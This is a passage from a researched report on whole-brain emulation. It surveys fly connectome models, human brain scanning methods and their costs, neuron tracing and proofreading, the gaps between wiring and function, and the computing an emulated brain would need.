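In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the connectome a larger role by using the fly's wiring as the layout of the controller itself. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning to move a simulated body, and it moved stably in several kinds of task. They also compared it with a rewired network, which shows that such a comparison is practical for a walking fly.

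### The complete male fly

Eon's model had no nerve cord, but a newer map includes one. Researchers at Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other institutions have mapped the entire central nervous system of an adult male fly, including the eyes' processing centres and the ventral nerve cord. Their paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Cell* in September. The map has 166,700 neurons, and Google, quoted by Gizmodo, describes it as the largest brain map yet by number of neurons.

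Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports demonstrations with *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Other programmers soon added demonstrations with *Minecraft*, parallel parking and Bitcoin trading.

According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, Alex Wormuth, who developed the *Doom* version, fed each frame of the game into the simulated fly's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to operate the controls. When the player took damage, the program sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells.

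A fly has no neurons for game actions such as firing a shotgun, so the developer has to decide which parts of the picture excite which neurons, and which neural activity presses which button. The newsletter article *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists other choices that the wiring map leaves open, including when neurons fire, how synapse counts become connection strengths and whether connections can change. These choices could produce good play even if the wiring contributed nothing. Success in a game would therefore be evidence that the wiring contributes only if the same set-up did worse with the connections shuffled.

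### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, ran that comparison on two simpler tasks. They built a network with the male fly's layout of about 25.6 million connections and trained the strength of every connection. They also trained control networks, in which they swapped the connections at random but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

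In the first task, the network had to add two whole numbers whose sum was at most 100. In the second, it received signals through the fly's leg sensors, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another, and had to match these signals with a sentence that described the events in the right order.

| Task | Fly's wiring | Rewired networks | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding new pairs of numbers | 93% | 68% | Under 1% |
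| Matching events to sentences, average of four set-ups | 62% | 44% | 17% |

In one of the four language set-ups, Cho and colleagues made 20 different rewired networks. The best scored 59%, compared with 71% for the fly's wiring. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a single unusually poor rewiring, although all the results depend on the wiring map of a single fly.

The fly's layout clearly helped, perhaps simply because many of its neurons connect to each other in both directions. About 30% of its connections belong to such pairs, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired networks. Cho and colleagues suggest testing random networks that keep this feature. If those did equally well, engineers could copy the feature and ignore the rest of the map.

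Other comparisons have given mixed results. Popular AI mentions a study that found no consistent advantage for real fly wiring in hashing, a way of turning data into short codes. Cho and colleagues cite another in which small pieces of the fly connectome performed about as well as random networks but were more robust to losing neurons.

Cho and colleagues' result is more relevant to AI design than to fly behaviour. They ignored how many synapses each connection has and whether it excites or inhibits, and set every connection's strength by training. Their result therefore shows that a fly's layout can be a good starting point for learning, but not how much of a fly's behaviour the layout determines. Shiu and colleagues' shuffled simulations are better evidence on that question, because their model used the fly's own synapse counts and had no training that could make up for bad wiring.

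### Whether any of these models is an emulation

None of the three fly models with published details meets all of Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for a minimal brain emulation:

| Criterion | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | About 91% of the brain | No, only the motion circuits for one eye | Yes, including the nerve cord |
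| Accurate connectome | Yes | Partly, because one local circuit stands in for all 721 | Layout only |
| Diverse cell types | No, only excitatory and inhibitory | Yes, 64 types | No |
| At least point neurons | Yes | Partly, because its neurons don't spike | No |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes | Not applicable | No |

Shiu and colleagues' model comes closest to meeting Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria. Its 127,400 neurons are enough for their 90% threshold, but not for the 95% threshold on their website. Its clearest failure is that it treats all neurons alike except for whether they excite or inhibit. Eon's version has about 140,000 neurons and would pass either threshold, but it treats cell types the same way. Giving it a body doesn't help it meet the criteria, because they concern only the brain.

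The criteria fit Lappalainen and colleagues' model less well. Many neurons in the early stages of a fly's visual system signal without spikes, so leaving spikes out is partly accurate.

Models of other animals do no better overall. Zanichelli and colleagues rated published models of the worm, fish, fly, mouse and human from 0 to 3 on ten features, and none scored highly on all ten.

A fly model that passes may not be far off. Somebody could build one by combining the coverage of Shiu and colleagues' model with separate properties for each cell type, which Lappalainen and colleagues' model already has for vision. The neurons in the male fly map are already sorted into 11,710 types, but for most of the fly's brain nobody has measured how the neurons of each type respond.

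## Can a human brain be scanned?

Researchers have already mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in enough detail to show its synapses. No known law of physics prevents them from mapping a whole brain this way, but a whole brain is about a million times larger, and the person would have to be dead before it was scanned.

To follow nerve fibres only 50 nanometres wide, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. No method comes close to this detail in a living person. The most powerful magnetic resonance scanners have voxels about half a millimetre across, at least 25,000 times too wide. Microscopes can show single cells in a living animal's brain, but only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres, because brain tissue scatters light.

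### Electron microscopy

Electron microscopes can resolve far smaller details than light microscopes can. A typical project goes through these steps:

1. Technicians pump a fixative through the brain's blood vessels at death, which locks the cells' structure in place.
2. They cut the brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, because chemicals soak into tissue slowly and the equipment can't take larger pieces.
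3. They stain each slab with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out, and harden it in resin.
4. A diamond knife shaves the slab into slices about 30 nanometres thick.
5. The microscope sweeps electron beams across each slice and records the pattern of electrons that comes back or passes through.
6. Software lines up the pictures and stacks them into a three-dimensional image.

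In another version, an ion beam removes 5 to 20 nanometres of tissue from the surface after each picture. Both versions permanently destroy the brain.

The images show membranes, synapses and even the tiny sacs that hold neurotransmitters. But two synapses that look alike may contain different receptors. Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between some neurons, are also hard to find in the images because they are only about 2 nanometres wide.

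### Expansion microscopy

An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy, the method in davidad's plan, gets around this limit by swelling the tissue.

Technicians fix the brain, cut it into sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, and soak each section in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue. They then loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together and add water. The gel swells and pulls the parts of each cell apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. A second gel can expand the sample again. Finally, the technicians add a fluorescent dye that sticks to proteins in general, and antibodies that mark particular ones. The process takes four or five days. It destroys the tissue as thoroughly as slicing does, because the proteins have lost their natural shape and most of the sample is now water.

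Zanichelli and colleagues describe the leading example, a method called LICONN, which enlarges tissue about 16 times in each direction. Its effective resolution is about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 nanometres in depth, enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex. It can also distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and locate gap junctions. Other researchers have marked more than 20 proteins in one sample by staining it repeatedly.

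Expansion microscopy shows only the molecules that researchers label, and it is unproven on large samples. A human brain enlarged 16 times in each dimension would fill almost five cubic metres, and researchers don't yet know how to keep distortion and staining consistent across that much gel.

### X-rays and barcodes

X-rays penetrate tissue that light and electrons can't, so researchers could image thick pieces without cutting them into billions of slices. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to map a whole human brain this way with synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, and at that speed a human brain would take a little over two years. But its voxels are 300 nanometres across, too large to show synapses, and scanning at 10 nanometres would require 27,000 times as many. A different X-ray technique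 has resolved single synapses in small frozen samples. Finer images require higher doses of radiation, which eventually damage the sample.

Molecular barcoding addresses another problem, which is losing track of a neuron partway along its length. Researchers use viruses to carry genes into the brain so that each neuron makes its own random mixture of marker proteins. If a fibre disappears into a damaged slice and two candidates emerge on the other side, the mixture shows which one continues it. The research organisation E11 Bio has tried this with 18 proteins in about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. It matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres and made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than with a single colour.

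Twenty-five proteins, each either present or absent, would give 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. Around 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each one, though their positions would usually distinguish them. Delivery is a bigger difficulty, since a virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The neurons also have to make the proteins while alive, so people would need the gene treatment before they died, and the method could not help with brains already in storage.

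### The largest maps so far

The largest human brain map covers a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. The piece is about the size of half a grain of rice (Jain, 2024, *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*). The largest mouse map comes from the MICrONS project, which took more than 150 neuroscientists seven years (Superinteressante, *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*). The team also recorded the mouse's neurons while it watched videos, so the map links wiring to activity.

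| | Mouse visual cortex | Human temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 1 mm³ | About 1.05 mm³ |
| Share of the whole brain | 0.2% | 0.00009% |
| Slices | 25,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Neurons | About 120,000 | About 16,000 |
| Synapses that software detected | 523 million | 150 million |
| Size of the data | 1.6 petabytes | 1.4 petabytes |
| Corrected by people | About 1,700 axons | 104 cells |

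The human percentage is based on a brain volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007% in one place, which is about right for a large brain, and 0.000001% in another, which is far too small.

Imaging the human sample took 326 days. At that pace, one microscope would need about a million years to get through the whole brain.

The next step is to map ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. A Harvard-led team is mapping that much of the hippocampus, apparently despite cuts to its US government funding in 2025. The Allen Institute in Seattle has a five-year project to image up to ten cubic millimetres of the circuits linking the cortex and basal ganglia. In May 2026, the institute still described what had been mapped in mice as "a portion of the mouse visual cortex". The makers of the complete male fly map also hope to apply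 their software to mice eventually, according to The New Indian Express's *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. A mouse has about 420 times as many neurons as that fly.

### From volume to microscopes and money

If voxels are 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them (100,000 along each edge), and a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹.

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan in parallel. Such a machine might average 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime and sample changes. At that rate, it would cover about 6.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years. A similar estimate for expansion microscopy can start from LICONN's test, which covered a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours.

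| Method | Voxels per second | Microscope-years for a human brain | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 200 million | 190,000 | The machines exist, but nobody has run them on a whole mammalian brain |
| Expansion microscopy, as in LICONN | 17 million | 890,000 | Dense tracing in a tiny sample |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 946 million | 16,000 | The speed, but only at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron |

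The last row combines LICONN's sample preparation with the optics of ExA-SPIM, a microscope that can image a whole expanded mouse brain in a day. Nobody has shown that the two work together at full speed. If researchers had to image the brain ten times at full resolution to see enough different proteins, the total would rise to 160,000 microscope-years, nearly as many as for electron microscopy.

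The electron-microscopy figure is also optimistic. It projects that, at the same speed, 20 microscopes could scan a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain in four years, or 80 microscope-years, but no team has completed such a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues say elsewhere that a five-year mouse scan would need 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years, which scales to 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years for a human brain. They also cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. These estimates differ by about a factor of three, which is modest given that nobody has tried to scan a human brain this way.

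Resolution makes a bigger difference. Doubling the width of each voxel to 20 nanometres would cut the work by a factor of eight, to about 24,000 microscope-years. But the thinnest fibres would then be only two or three voxels wide and much harder to trace.

Scanning a human brain in four years would take about 47,500 electron microscopes. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to buy, and about the same again to maintain over three to five years. The total would be roughly $50 billion to $950 billion, though the low end is unlikely because the fastest machines cost several million dollars each. At today's hourly cost of $1,000 to $5,000 per machine, the scan would cost $1.7 trillion to $8 trillion.

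Expansion microscopy with the faster optics would need about 4,000 microscopes to finish in the same four years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $1 billion or less. Staff, buildings, chemicals and data processing would add to both totals, but the difference in cost is large enough that expansion microscopy is the more promising route if it works at scale.

### Tracing the neurons

To turn a stack of images into a connectome, software has to work out which voxels belong to the same neuron. Its mistakes either break one neuron into pieces (split errors) or join two neurons together (merge errors).

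Small alignment errors matter because neurons are so long. An axon, the neuron's output fibre, crosses 50,000 slices in one millimetre if each slice is 20 nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues cite alignment software that leaves only 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. If that rate applied here, a one-millimetre axon would still pass through about 30 misaligned pairs, although many of them might do no harm.

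Gaps between pieces of tissue cause similar trouble. Google's Michał Januszewski says in *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* (International Business Times) that his team used generative AI to fill in the seams between blocks of the male fly's tissue, which made later tracing easier. The filled-in tissue is a guess, and a wrong guess could connect the wrong fibres.

People then have to find and correct the errors. This work, called proofreading, has accounted for more than 95% of the cost of some electron-microscopy projects. In the human sample, it took over 3.5 hours per neuron. In the mouse sample, a neuron with a long, branching axon takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour.

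The cost of mapping neurons has fallen quickly. In 2025 dollars, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, including preparation and imaging, while recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To do it for less than $10 billion, researchers would have to bring the cost down to about 12 cents per neuron.

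The latest software might provide much of that reduction. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent AI methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more. One system, PATHFINDER, generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, then uses a second model to check, over a larger area, whether each result has a plausible shape. Its developers reported in a 2025 preprint that people could proofread 84 times as much tissue with its help, though they tested it on high-quality images from one kind of microscope.

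At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years. An 84-fold improvement would reduce this to about 1.8 million years, which is still 180,000 people working for a decade. The figure could be lower, because four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, where many are small and simple. It could also be higher, because most neurons in the cubic millimetre had fibres that extended beyond the sample, and a whole-brain team would have to follow them to the end. Either way, software would have to do nearly all the proofreading.

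### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, the raw images of a human brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes, enough to fill 2.4 billion one-terabyte drives. Using thirty colour channels, each marking a different molecule, would raise that to about 72 zettabytes. One estimate put the world's entire storage capacity in 2025 at 16 zettabytes.

Compression makes the data much more manageable. Researchers have shrunk electron-microscope images by a factor of 128 without making the neurons harder to trace. The same compression would reduce the single-channel scan to about 19 exabytes, and large commercial data centres can already hold several exabytes each. Moving the data is feasible too, since a one-year scan would produce about 5 terabits a second after compression, and Google has shown that the network inside one of its data centres can carry 13,000 terabits a second.

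Compression that preserves the wiring might lose other detail. If a small structure inside the cells later turned out to matter, the team couldn't rescan the brain to recover it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect early projects to keep much more detail than the wiring alone requires.

### What automation can't speed up

Software can align images, trace cells and find mistakes, and this work should keep getting cheaper as AI improves. Every corrected neuron also becomes training data for the next version of the software. Proofreading has been the most expensive part of connectomics, but it could become one of the cheapest if AI systems can take it over completely.

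Scanning a brain requires handling every cubic millimetre of tissue, even with better software. Gels take time to set and stains take time to soak in, however capable the people or machines in charge are. Processing thousands of samples at once would require thousands of workstations and microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the facilities to modern semiconductor plants. Robots could do much of the labour, and faster cameras could reduce the number of microscopes, so these obstacles are mainly a matter of money and engineering.

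Damage is harder to fix. If a slab tears or a stain fails, the information in that slab may be lost permanently. A team that wants a typical human brain could replace the slab with one from another donor, but a team trying to copy a particular person has only one brain. It would need to practice first on mice and on other people's brains, until it made almost no mistakes.

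## Can a scan be turned into a brain that works and learns?

A complete scan of a human brain, with every fibre traced correctly, would show which neurons connect and how large each synapse is. Researchers would still have to find out how each neuron responds to its inputs and how those responses change as the brain learns.

### What the wiring leaves open

An electron-microscope map contains little or nothing about:

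- the strength of each synapse, meaning how far one spike moves the receiving neuron's voltage;
- the receptors on the receiving side, which help decide whether a transmitter excites the neuron or inhibits it;
- the ion channels, which set how much input makes a neuron fire and how quickly it recovers;
- the chemical signals that drift between cells and change how they respond.

A team could try to fill these gaps by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until it produced the same activity. But very different settings can produce the same activity, even in a circuit of only two neurons.

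Say the map shows ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B. In the recording, B stays silent when A spikes once, and fires when A spikes twice in quick succession. Both columns of this invented example fit the map and the recording perfectly:

| | Weak synapses, low threshold | Strong synapses, high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in B's voltage for each spike in A | 5 mV | 10 mV |
| Rise that B needs in order to fire | 8 mV | 16 mV |
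| A spikes once | B silent | B silent |
| A spikes twice | B fires | B fires |
| A spikes twice after a chemical signal raises B's threshold by 3 mV | B silent | B fires |

The two versions differ only in the last row, which the recording didn't include. A modeller who picked the wrong version would find no error until the animal's chemistry changed.

An experimenter could settle the question by directly raising B's voltage by 10 mV, which would make B fire in the first version but not in the second. Zanichelli and colleagues find that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and they want many more experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off. One such experiment is enough for this pair, but a human brain has 170 trillion synapses.

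### Signal flow in the worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this experiment for most of the neurons in a worm's head, in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used worms genetically modified so that their neurons responded to light. They activated one neuron at a time, usually for less than a second, and recorded calcium activity in the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then activated the same neurons in a computer model based on the connectome and compared the results.

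Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs with a stronger predicted response tended to have a stronger real one. But the model predicted the sizes of the responses so badly that guessing the average for every pair would have been more accurate. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs of the model's connections to their measurements, without adding any connections. The match improved but was still poor.

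This is partly because some signals travel outside the wiring. When the team activated a neuron called RID, three kinds of neuron responded strongly, although the connectome contains no strong path to them. In mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides and similar chemicals, those responses were weak or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, so a modeller can't treat them as a slow background influence.

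Neuropeptides can also reverse the apparent sign of a connection. The worm's neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

The worms in this experiment were held still, and the genetic changes had made them sluggish, so their signals may differ from those of normal worms. Some of the mismatch could come from the connectome model's assumptions about timing. Drifting peptides may matter less in large brains, where they have further to travel. Still, the measured responses predicted the activity of unstimulated worms better than the model did, which is good evidence that the wiring diagram leaves out something important.

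### What a synapse's size reveals

In the mouse cortex, anatomy is a better guide to the strength of a connection. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from pairs of connected neurons in brain slices, then found the synapses between them with an electron microscope. A synapse's strength rose in proportion to its size. We could therefore roughly estimate the strength of each synapse of this kind from a scan, without measuring it in a living brain.

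They also found that a synapse has on average at least 2.7 sites where it can release transmitter, while many neuroscientists had assumed only one. A synapse with several release sites can produce responses of several sizes, so a single fixed strength leaves out some of its behaviour.

Schuhknecht, who worked on these experiments, describes the methods in a doctoral thesis. The sample was narrow, consisting only of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, from one layer of one region in mice 21 to 40 days old. The team made the first neuron spike only once every five or ten seconds, and analysed only periods in which the responses stayed stable for at least 100 repetitions. This is a sensible way to measure a synapse's usual strength, but it excludes the changes an emulation would need in order to learn.

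Counting synapses is a less reliable way to estimate a connection's strength than measuring them. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes earlier recordings from rat cortex in which the strength of connections varied 20-fold but depended only weakly on the number of synapses. Simulations suggested that the variation came mainly from differences in the probability that a synapse releases transmitter when a spike arrives. In flies, *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* warns that two connections with the same count could still differ in strength. Shiu and colleagues assume in their fly model that such connections are equally strong.

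Wiring also gives clues to what neurons do. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the MICrONS map and recordings from the same mouse. It compared the partners of 148 neurons with cells that came within 5 micrometres of the same axons without forming a synapse. Neurons with similar responses to videos were more likely to connect, and their synapses tended to be larger.

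This could help modellers guess a neuron's role from its partners. But it is an average tendency among excitatory neurons in one mouse, and any particular cell could still have one of many roles.

### Predicting the mouse cortex from recordings

Some of the most accurate models of the mouse visual cortex don't use a wiring diagram. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching videos. The team then kept the central part of the network fixed and fitted the rest to new mice.

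With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the model's predictions reached a typical correlation of 0.65 with the real responses, where 1 is the best any model could do given the noise. Networks trained on only one mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos.

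This model is a simulation by the definitions used here. It calculates each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's behaviour. It has no connections between neurons that correspond to those in the cortex, so it could not predict how silencing one cell in the mouse would affect that cell's neighbours.

The model can also identify some anatomical cell types from neurons' responses, but emulation requires working out responses from anatomy. Wang and colleagues' method needs recordings from a living animal for every neuron it predicts, and such recordings can't be made from a preserved human brain.

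### From milliseconds to days

Predicting a response to a video takes seconds, but a working brain also changes over hours and weeks. The processes involved get harder to measure as they get slower:

| Timescale | What happens | What a modeller can use |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Inputs change a neuron's voltage until it spikes | Well-tested equations, though the values differ between cells |
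| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with repeated use | Good models for some kinds of synapse |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength for longer | Rules based mostly on laboratory stimulation |
| Days to weeks | Synapses grow and disappear, and sleep helps memories last | Partial knowledge of many interacting molecules |

A common learning rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron spikes just before the receiving one. If Δt is the gap between the spikes, the change in strength is:

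Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap between spikes grows. With A = 1% and τ = 20 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond gap strengthens the synapse by 0.61%, and a 40-millisecond gap by 0.14%. When the spikes come in the opposite order, the synapse weakens.

The equation has no term for dopamine, stress, sleep or the supply of proteins, all of which affect what an animal remembers. Researchers can add such terms, but a scan can't provide the data needed to choose their values, because it records the brain at only one moment. Researchers can stimulate neurons in a dish and examine them at different times, but the activity of these neurons may be unlike that of neurons in a living brain.

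### What a frozen emulation could do

A team that solved only the fast processes would have a frozen emulation, one whose synapses could not change in lasting ways. If the synapse strengths were right, it might recognise a friend's face, finish a sentence or describe a childhood holiday, because the original brain had already stored the information needed. It might also keep a phone number in mind for a few seconds, since ongoing activity can hold some information without lasting changes.

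A frozen copy of a brain would forget a number as soon as its attention moved elsewhere. A frozen copy of a doctor might suggest a diagnosis for a case described in one paragraph, but after a long consultation it would not remember how the conversation began. It would be worse off than the patient H.M., who could still learn new physical skills with practice. Written notes would help only as long as the copy could read everything relevant at once.

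Even the fast behaviour of a frozen emulation might not stay accurate. Living neurons adjust themselves when they become too active or too quiet. If a team froze these adjustments too, a small imbalance could grow until the emulation fell silent or had something like a seizure. A frozen emulation would therefore be most useful for short experiments that researchers could restart from the same state.

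### Whether small errors would change a person

Adding plasticity would let an emulation learn, but slightly wrong learning rules could gradually change its personality.

The argument for this worry is that the brain's learning depends on delicate chemistry, even though its moment-to-moment working is robust. Besides the antidepressants mentioned earlier, the evidence includes anti-anxiety drugs called benzodiazepines, which make it harder to form new memories. Some studies have also linked a one-letter difference in the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in memory and attention. Losing a night's sleep impairs memory too. Yet some people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue.

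This evidence is weaker than it looks. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition, which is part of the brain's fast signalling, so their effect on memory doesn't show that a small error in a learning rule would affect memory too. Single genes usually have small effects on thinking, and these are often hard to reproduce. Brain damage can also change personality, especially when it affects the front of the brain, so the contrast between robust thinking and delicate learning isn't clear enough to support the argument. Most people who take antidepressants are still recognisably themselves.

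However, the effects of an error in a learning rule can build up. Suppose a synapse in the living brain gains 5% of its strength each day through use and loses 5% through forgetting, so its strength stays the same. If an emulation sets the gain at 5.5%, the synapse grows by 0.5% a day and doubles in strength in about 139 days. A real brain has mechanisms that would probably limit such growth, and an emulation would need accurate versions of those too.

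The effects of drugs and genes therefore give good reason to expect that some molecular errors would alter mood or memory, but they don't show how large an error could be before it changed someone's personality. Researchers could investigate this in animals by running an emulated mouse for several months and comparing it with living mice from the same inbred strain. Training a substitute rule until the emulation performed well would not answer the question, and would add the safety problem described earlier.

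### How much of a brain anyone can record

Checking such a model would be easier if researchers could record every neuron in a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes.

| Animal | Largest share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% |
| Worm | About 50% |
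| Mouse | 1–2% |
| Human | Close to 0% |

Even these shares come mostly from calcium imaging, which often takes only one to 30 images a second. Electrodes are fast enough to detect each spike, but they record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time. Voltage imaging, which uses molecules that glow according to a cell's voltage, may be able to record many neurons at high speed. It has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, but only for short periods.

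Most recordings last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head held in place, so they miss much of its normal behaviour and nearly all of its long-term learning. They also miss most of the brain's chemistry, because researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that influence neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Schons thinks reliable whole-brain recording may soon be possible in small insects, but may not be possible in mice until late this century, if ever. Recording is difficult because a microscope or electrode has to reach deep tissue without harming the animal. Researchers can cut up a dead brain and scan it for as long as necessary, so they will probably be able to scan large brains well before they can record them completely.

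### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two well-known projects tried to model large brains before they had a complete scan of one. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project followed in 2013 with related goals and about €1 billion to spend over a decade.

Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain, one of them with 4.2 million neurons. That is roughly 2% of a rat's neurons, if a rat has three times as many as a mouse. The modellers had no complete map to copy, so they relied on assumptions about which neurons connect.

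Other teams have faced the same shortage of data. Schons describes a 2020 model of 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Its makers estimated the connections from several datasets, then adjusted them until the model's activity resembled recordings. As with neurons A and B, a good match doesn't show that the settings are right.

Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". He argues that conditions are better now, since in 2005 there wasn't even a computer model of a worm, and researchers have since mapped whole insect brains. This is a fair reply about wiring, but it is less convincing about the properties of mammalian neurons and synapses, most of which nobody has measured. The two projects give us reason not to judge a model by how many neurons it has, but they don't show that emulation would fail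 if modellers had the missing data.

### Learning the missing values from small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to collect those data in small animals first, then use them to interpret scans of larger brains. The plan has five steps:

1. Record nearly all the neurons of a living worm, fish or fly, and activate or silence chosen cells to see what changes.
2. Scan the same animal's brain, with labels for important molecules as well as the wiring.
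3. Train a model to predict how neurons and synapses behave from their structure and molecules.
4. Test its predictions on animals that it has not seen.
5. Apply it to a scan of a mammal's brain, where complete recordings are impossible.

Holler and colleagues' result is a small example of the third step, because it gives a way to calculate the strength of one kind of synapse from its size. The full step would also have to account for receptors, ion channels and learning.

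Some evidence suggests that such rules could carry over between mammals. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (de Kock and Feldmeyer, 2023) reviewed recordings from humans and laboratory animals. The median response to a single spike was 0.5 mV and was very similar across species. It varied more with the types of cell involved, from 0.1 to 1.4 mV, so a scan would have to identify cell types accurately.

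Moving from a fly to a mammal is much harder. Glutamate inhibits many neurons in the fly but is the main excitatory transmitter in the human cortex, so a model trained only on flies could treat most cortical connections as inhibitory. Molecular labels would help, because the model could learn what each receptor does instead of what each transmitter usually does. But some human receptors and cell types have no close equivalent in a fly, so researchers would probably need to add measurements from small pieces of mouse brain and from human tissue removed during surgery.

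Prediction errors are another concern, especially when they are mostly in the same direction. If a neuron has 10,000 equally strong synapses, all active at once, and the model's estimate for each is off by about 50% in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel out and the total input is off by only about 0.5%. If every estimate is 5% too high, the total is also 5% too high. A model trained on data from the wrong species would probably make this second kind of error.

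The plan also covers how neurons respond in more detail than how they learn. Researchers could train some small animals, then scan them alongside untrained ones to look for differences. But a fly lives for only weeks, so studying flies can't show how a memory lasts for 40 years.

The data for the first two steps barely exist. Recordings and connectomes from the same animal are very rare, and Schons wrote in October 2025 that no connectome had molecular labels yet. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on how accurate a model must be to be "good enough".

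Another MIT student, Davy Deng, argues in the same article that the worm is the best place to start. He wants to supplement its wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. The worm would also provide a clear test of the wider plan. Researchers could train a model on some worms, then test whether it could predict another worm's responses from its scan alone. If the model failed on a worm with 302 neurons, there would be little reason to trust the approach for a human brain with 86 billion.

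## Would emulations arrive in time and be affordable to run?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that a working model built from a scan of a human brain would probably arrive after AGI and cost far more to run than the AI systems it would compete with. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, with the first human emulation at least a year after AGI. By then, AI could do almost any thinking job more cheaply, so an emulation would be worth having only for work that specifically requires a human mind.

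### The computing one brain needs

Whether emulations would arrive in time and be affordable to run depends on how much biology they include. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues consider two scenarios near the lower end of that range. The simpler one uses point neurons. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five connected compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Neither scenario includes lasting plasticity, so neither emulation could retain anything new it learned.

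The memo's appendix breaks down the detailed scenario, which advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond:

| Part of the model | Number | Operations per second for each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |

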